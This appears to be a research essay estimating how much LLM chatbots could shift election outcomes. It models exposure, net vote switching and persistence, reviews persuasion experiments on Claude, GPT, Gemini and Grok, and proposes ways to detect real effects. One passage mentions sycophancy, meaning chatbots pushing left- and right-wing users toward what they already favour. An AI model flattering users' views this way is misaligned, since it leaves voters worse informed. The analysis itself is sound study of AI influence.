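Research on chatbots goes out of date quickly. Lin and colleagues surveyed Americans from August to early November 2024, and their reviewers approved the final version in August 2025. By then, many users had switched to newer models. Reviewers had also objected that the team tested too few models to support conclusions about LLMs in general.

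Findings about older models may not hold for newer ones. Earlier research had found that LLMs were no more persuasive than ordinary campaign methods. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI with 19,145 participants and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok was the least.

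Experiments with older chatbots probably understate what a chatbot can do when someone tells it to persuade. It is harder to say whether they understate or overstate unintended influence. A newer model may know more facts and explain them better, which would increase its influence, but its maker may also have trained it to give both sides, which would reduce it. The choice of model may also matter less in ordinary use, since Hewitt and colleagues found no clear differences between their six models, although their groups were small.

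The best remedy is to repeat the experiment whenever an important new model comes out, with the same questions, kind of participants and control group. If researchers also publish the full conversations, others can check whether a new model answers the same questions differently. This check costs much less than recruiting thousands of people, and a large change in the answers would justify paying for a new experiment.

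## From individual shifts to election results

Multiplying exposure, switching and persistence gives an estimate for a whole election:

change in a party's vote share = share of voters exposed × net share of them who switch × share of the switches that survive to election day.

The net share is the percentage of exposed voters who switch to a party minus the percentage who leave it. Each switch from party B to party A takes a vote from B and adds one to A, so the margin between them changes by twice as much as A's share.

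Suppose 13% of voters are exposed, as in the British survey of 2024, and every switch lasts. A net switch of 1 percentage point adds 0.13 points to A's share and 0.26 points to its margin. In an election with 10 million votes, 1.3 million people would have asked a chatbot, a net 13,000 of them would have switched to A, and the margin would have moved by 26,000 votes. Other assumptions give quite different results:

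| Voters exposed | Net switch among them | Switches that survive | Change in A's share | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 point | all | 0.13 points | 0.26 points |
| 13% | 5 points | all | 0.65 points | 1.30 points |
| 13% | 5 points | 40% | 0.26 points | 0.52 points |
| 13% | 1 point | 40% | 0.05 points | 0.10 points |
| 8% | 1 point | 40% | 0.03 points | 0.06 points |

The 8% is Pew's figure for the 2026 midterms, and 40% is about what remained of GPT-4o's effect after a month. How much of an effect remains also depends on how researchers measure it. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower college tuition fees of state residents. The average answer to three five-point questions initially shifted by 0.36 points, and 57% of that shift (0.21 points) remained after five weeks. But the share of people who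 supported the tuition policy initially rose by about 13 percentage points and was only about 5 points higher at the follow-up, so 38% of the increase remained. The second measure covers only one of the three questions, but it is closer to a vote because it counts each person as either a supporter or not.

The estimate shrinks further if chatbots lean in opposite directions. If 70% of exposed voters use a chatbot that moves 1 in 100 of them to A, and the other 30% use one that moves 1 in 100 to B, the net switch to A is 0.4% of exposed voters. The margin then changes by 0.10 points, or by 0.04 if only 40% of the switches last.

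The formula leaves out turnout. A supporter of B who stays home because of a chatbot's answer changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

### A new opinion is not a new vote

The 5-point rows are not necessarily realistic, even though Aldahoul and colleagues found that a chat box beside a policy question moved answers by 5 percentage points. Those answers were about subjects such as gun control and policing, and a voter who changes their mind about a register of police misconduct may still prefer their usual party on everything else.

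Opinions and actions can also respond to different things. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, attitudes and signatures did not move together. The amount people learned was a good predictor of how much their attitudes changed, but not of whether they signed. Since ordinary chatbots mostly provide information, they may change more opinions than votes.

Potter and colleagues came closer to measuring votes. Biden's simulated margin grew by 3.9 points, equivalent to a net switch of about 2 points. If 13% of voters were exposed and the effect lasted in full until they voted, it would move an election's margin by 0.5 points. That estimate is probably too high for ordinary use, because the models were given opinionated instructions and the 3.9-point figure had no control group.

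### Direction matters more than reach

A chatbot could change many votes without changing a result. Suppose a million people ask one for advice, and the advice leads one in ten to vote for a candidate they would not otherwise have chosen, which is far more than any experiment suggests. If each switch is independent and as likely to help candidate A as candidate B, about 50,000 people switch each way. Chance would typically leave one side ahead by only about 316 switchers.

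Now suppose the chatbot has a slight lean, so that 5.5% of users switch to A and 4.5% switch to B. The number of changed votes is the same, but A gains 10,000 switchers. The difference grows with the number of users:

| People who ask | Typical gain for one side by chance, no lean | Gain for A with the slight lean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 316 | 10,000 |
| 2 million | 447 | 20,000 |
| 4 million | 632 | 40,000 |

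Quadrupling the number of users quadruples the gain from a lean toward one side but only doubles the gain from random errors. So the number of chatbot users does little to predict who benefits unless the direction of the effect is also known.

Many of the faults that audits find should largely cancel out in the vote total. A made-up statistic may help one side in one conversation and the other side in the next. Sycophancy pushes left-wing and right-wing users in opposite directions, but this cancels out only if both sides have similar numbers of users who are about equally easy to sway. These faults can still leave individual voters worse informed.

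Chatbot errors stop being independent when millions of people use the same few models. If a popular chatbot misstates a candidate's position on rent control, it may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks. Competing models can also share a political lean, since their makers train them on similar text in similar ways. Most audits find that the main chatbots lean left, but this doesn't establish that they all push voters towards the same party. Some models took conservative positions on particular issues, and Gemini recommended Germany's far-right AfD too often.

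The best experimental hint of a shared direction comes from the 2026 study of newer models by Chen and colleagues. In its second experiment, chatbots argued against each participant's own view on a higher minimum wage or on tuition for undocumented immigrants. All four models had larger effects when they argued for the Democratic position:

| Model | Effect when arguing for the Democratic position | Effect when arguing for the Republican position |
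|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 points | 12 points |
| GPT-5 | 21 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 | 21 points | 10 points |
| Grok 4 | 17 points | 8 points |

If the models cause this gap, even a chatbot that argued equally often for both sides would move opinion to the left. But the two columns describe different people, because only opponents of a policy heard arguments for it. Those opponents may have been easier to persuade, or the Democratic case may be stronger on these two issues. The researchers list both possibilities and also suspect that Prolific attracts unusual conservatives.

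*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers focus too much on how persuasive a message is and too little on how many people see it. That is good advice for studying a campaign, which aims to help a particular side, but it is unclear which side everyday chatbot use helps.

### How close elections are

Some elections are decided by fewer votes than even a small shift could move. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Donald Trump won Michigan by 0.2 points in 2016, and Joe Biden won Georgia by 0.2 points in 2020. A shift of 0.26 points away from the winner would have been just enough to reverse the result in either state. In 2024, Trump won Wisconsin by 0.9 points and Pennsylvania by 1.7, so a shift of 1.3 points would have reversed the result in Wisconsin but not in Pennsylvania.

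Most contests have wider margins than this. Imagine 100 races in which A's margins are spread evenly from a 10-point defeat to a 10-point victory, with five races in each point. If a shared lean adds 0.26 points to A's margin everywhere, it changes the winner in about one race. A lean of 1.3 points changes six or seven, and a lean of 0.04 points usually changes none. A small lean is unlikely to decide any particular race, but it could decide a few out of several hundred, all in favour of the same party.

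### Receiving a message and accepting it

In 2025 Chen and colleagues compared campaign chatbots with advertisements, using the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. Chatbots were no better than ads at getting people to accept a message. In one experiment, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed views on immigration about as much as a three-minute video of a teacher. In another, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and covered three issues, chatbots did no better than 30–60 second campaign ads.

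The two methods differ much more in how many people receive the message. An ad plays before a video whether or not the viewer wants it, but people have to choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot. When the researchers advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a conversation, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. At that rate, an ad shown to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and change about 57,000 opinions.

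The estimated cost per persuaded voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by that person's chance of changing their mind. Recruiting unpaid participants through ads on Meta cost $3.68 per conversation. With a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, one person in 20 changes their mind, so each persuaded voter costs about $74. Paying participants recruited on Meta lowered the estimate to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific lowered it to $48. The corresponding estimate for video ads was $100.

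Chatbots look cheaper mainly because of one assumption. People ignore ads more in real life than in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect would remain outside the survey. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. They left the chatbots' effect at 100%. Other choices reverse the result:

| Share of the survey effect that remains in real life | Ads, per persuaded voter | Chatbots, per persuaded voter |
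|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbots 100% (the published estimate) | $100 | $48–74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–74 |
| Ads 14%, chatbots 14% | $7 | $340–530 |

Discounting chatbots less is reasonable, because somebody who types replies is paying attention. But people recruited through Meta engaged less than the survey participants did, so 100% is too high. The "persuaded voters" changed their opinion on a policy, and nobody measured whether they voted differently.

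For everyday use, the problem of reception largely disappears. Pew's 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, nearly 20 times as many as the projected Meta campaign would reach, and no campaign has to pay to reach them. Acceptance is the weaker step, because an ordinary answer usually contains facts for both sides and doesn't press the user to agree.

### From survey effects to real campaigns

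Chatbots that researchers instruct to persuade have since outperformed ads. In an August 2025 experiment for the 2026 study, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9, but this comparison is weaker because a technical fault made the ad appear as a blank page. The researchers instead took the ad's effect from the 2025 study and adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants. Without the adjustment, the ad's effect was 9.7 points.

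In ordinary use, a chatbot would probably move people less than these did. In the second experiment, GPT-5 moved people 20 points when simply told to persuade, but only 11 when it had to rely on information. Claude and Grok, however, were slightly more persuasive when they had to rely on information. Conversations in which a chatbot acknowledged uncertainty or trade-offs, as ordinary assistants often do, also tended to produce smaller shifts. This is only a correlation, and a chatbot may hedge more with people who resist.

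The effect of campaign messages falls sharply as the outcome gets closer to a vote for a candidate in a general election:

| Source | Message | Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2026) | Short ad on immigration | Support for a policy, straight afterwards | 13.5 points |
| Coppock and colleagues | Presidential ads from 2016 | Vote intention, straight afterwards | 0.7 points |
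| Kalla and Broockman | Campaign contact in the last two months | Candidate choice in a real general election | 0.13 points |

*The small effects of political advertising are small* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) combined 59 experiments on 49 ads, conducted with 34,000 participants between March and November 2016. The effect on vote intention was too small to distinguish from zero, but could plausibly have been as high as 2 points. The ads moved candidate ratings by a statistically significant 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Coppock is quoted in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) as saying that such effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election."

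Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects in opposite directions among Democrats, Republicans and independents. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* corrects the p-value of one test for differences in the effect on vote choice from 0.96 to 0.0961. The result remains non-significant, but the evidence against such differences is a bit weaker than their article suggested.

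If a chatbot's effect shrank as much as an ad's does when the outcome is a presidential vote instead of a policy question, the 20.3-point effect on immigration would become about 1 point. This calculation is rough because the experiments differ in many other ways, but it suggests that a net switch of 1 point is a generous assumption for an ordinary chatbot in a presidential race.

Evidence from real campaigns suggests an even smaller number. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) reviewed 40 field experiments on mail, phone calls, home visits and ads, and added nine of their own in which canvassers spoke to voters at home. In the existing experiments, contact in the last two months of a general election changed about one vote in 800 (0.13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.29 to 0.55). The average effect in their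 own experiments was also about zero.

Their explanation is that voters near an election have already heard most of the arguments and can rely on party labels. Earlier contact seemed to move people by about 2 points when researchers measured immediately, but studies that measured later found no remaining effect. The experiment by Potter and colleagues fits the first case, because they measured the shift towards Biden immediately, about five months before the election.

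Campaign contact has a larger effect when voters can't use party labels to choose. It moved votes on ballot measures by 3.2 points on average (interval 1.4 to 5.0). Kalla and Broockman describe the 4.5-point estimate for party primaries as clearly significant, but its interval includes zero (−1.4 to 10.4).

If everyday chatbot answers had the same effect as campaign contact, and 13% of voters received them, the margin would change by 0.03 points in a general election and 0.84 points on a ballot measure. The comparison is inexact because a person who asks a chatbot wants an answer and has no obvious reason to distrust it, while a canvasser turns up uninvited and supports a side. But party labels should limit both kinds of influence, and voters have often told journalists that they use chatbots for the contests where those labels help least.

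### Whether effects have appeared in real elections

Simon and Tadepalli both argue that attention limits AI persuasion much more than skill does, though neither doubts that AI is persuasive. In the experiments reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers, and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as the canvassers. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says that getting somebody's attention is harder and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

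Tadepalli looks for effects in the 2026 midterms and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it from Republicans. If the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Foreign propaganda made with ChatGPT has also done badly. None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread.

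Linch (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Linch notes that the charity experiment involved donations of less than a pound, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of an average person and that of an average professional. Linch bases this judgement more on how little impact AI seems to have had in the world than on the experiments.

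These arguments are convincing about campaigns and propaganda but are much weaker evidence about everyday use. Most of the AI ads supported Republicans, while most audits find that ordinary chatbots lean left, so the polling error was in the direction expected from a shared lean. That doesn't mean chatbots caused the error. With 13% of voters exposed, moving the margin by four points would take a net switch of about 15 points among those voters, and it would have to happen too late for the polls to pick up. Any influence that built up over months would already have shown up in the polls.

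People who expect larger effects point out that users come to chatbots by choice, so the chatbots already have their attention. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, call an impact on elections "inevitable" because chatbots are increasingly replacing search engines. Tomaino studied AI persuasion to learn whether users could adopt an AI's biases, and found that people argued back less when they thought they were talking to a machine.

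Growing use makes a larger effect possible. If exposure doubled from 13% to 26%, a net switch of 1 point would move the margin by 0.52 points instead of 0.26. But in the British trial, chatbots and search engines moved policy views by similar amounts, so a voter who replaces search with a chatbot may end up with much the same opinions. An impact is inevitable only if chatbots change voters' views in ways that their previous sources did not.

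The lack of a visible effect is consistent with both sides of the dispute. In a poll of 1,000 people in a close race, sampling error typically moves the margin by about 3 points, roughly 12 times the 0.26-point estimate. Final results have no sampling error, but nobody knows what they would have been without chatbots. The sceptics' evidence makes a large shift unlikely but can't rule out a shift of a point or less.

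### What data could detect a shift

An experiment that encouraged a random half of its participants to ask a chatbot about the election would need a very large sample. If encouragement raised use by 20 percentage points and caused a net switch of 1 point among the extra users, researchers would need almost a million voters in each group to detect the effect reliably. That number would fall to about 200,000 if people's earlier vote intentions explained 80% of the variation in their votes.

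Accumulated effects are no easier to test. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that a short article or video clip could influence people for up to a week. But it concluded that an experiment to detect the combined effect of several doses of partisan media would need an unrealistically large number of people.

Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) measured the effect of online ads using official election results instead of surveys. They randomly assigned the ads and compared the Democratic vote share between precincts, the small areas in which American officials count votes. The ads appeared more than 1.1 million times and had a small effect.

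Researchers could use the same design for chatbots if a company agreed to vary its answers by area, such as by always giving both sides in some precincts and leaving the chatbot unchanged in others. Suppose 13% of voters ask the chatbot, the net share of them who switch candidates differs by 1 point between the two versions, and earlier results predict a precinct's vote share with a typical error of 3 points. The experiment would need about 8,400 precincts in each group, or about 330 if the difference were 5 points. But the company would be experimenting on a real election, and many voters might object even if the aim was to make the answers fairer.

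An unplanned change would raise fewer objections. If an update shifted a popular chatbot's political lean shortly before an election, researchers could compare how the vote changed in areas with many users and areas with few. Areas with many users probably have younger voters, who might have changed their votes anyway. The comparison would therefore be more convincing if a later update reversed the lean and the difference between the areas reversed too.

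Either design needs data on exposure as well as votes. Economists combine the two in a persuasion rate, the share of people who change their behaviour among those who received a message and would not otherwise have acted as it urged. *Blameocracy* (2025), a paper on political rhetoric and donations, gives the formula as

*f* = (*y*ₜ − *y*꜀) / (*r* × (*e*ₜ − *e*꜀)) × 1 / (1 − *y*₀).

For a vote, *y*ₜ and *y*꜀ are the party's shares in the treated and untreated areas, *e*ₜ and *e*꜀ are the shares of people with access to the message, *r* is the proportion of them it reaches, and *y*₀ is the share who would have voted for the party anyway. If the message reaches an extra 13% of voters and raises the party's share from 50% to 50.13%, the rate is 0.13/13 × 1/0.5, or 2%. This is equivalent to a net switch of 1 point among the extra voters reached, but the rate is twice as large because it counts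 only the half who didn't already support the party.

The answer depends heavily on *r*. In *Blameocracy*, the estimated rate is 0.94% if the rhetoric reached everyone it could have reached and 9.45% if it reached only a tenth of them. Chatbot companies could narrow this range by publishing how many people in each area ask about an election, without revealing what any individual asked.

Ballot measures are the most promising place to look for chatbots' influence on votes. Campaign contact has a larger effect on ballot measures than on general elections, and the sample needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. If chatbots followed the same pattern, detecting their influence would take about 1/600 as many voters for a ballot measure as for a general election.
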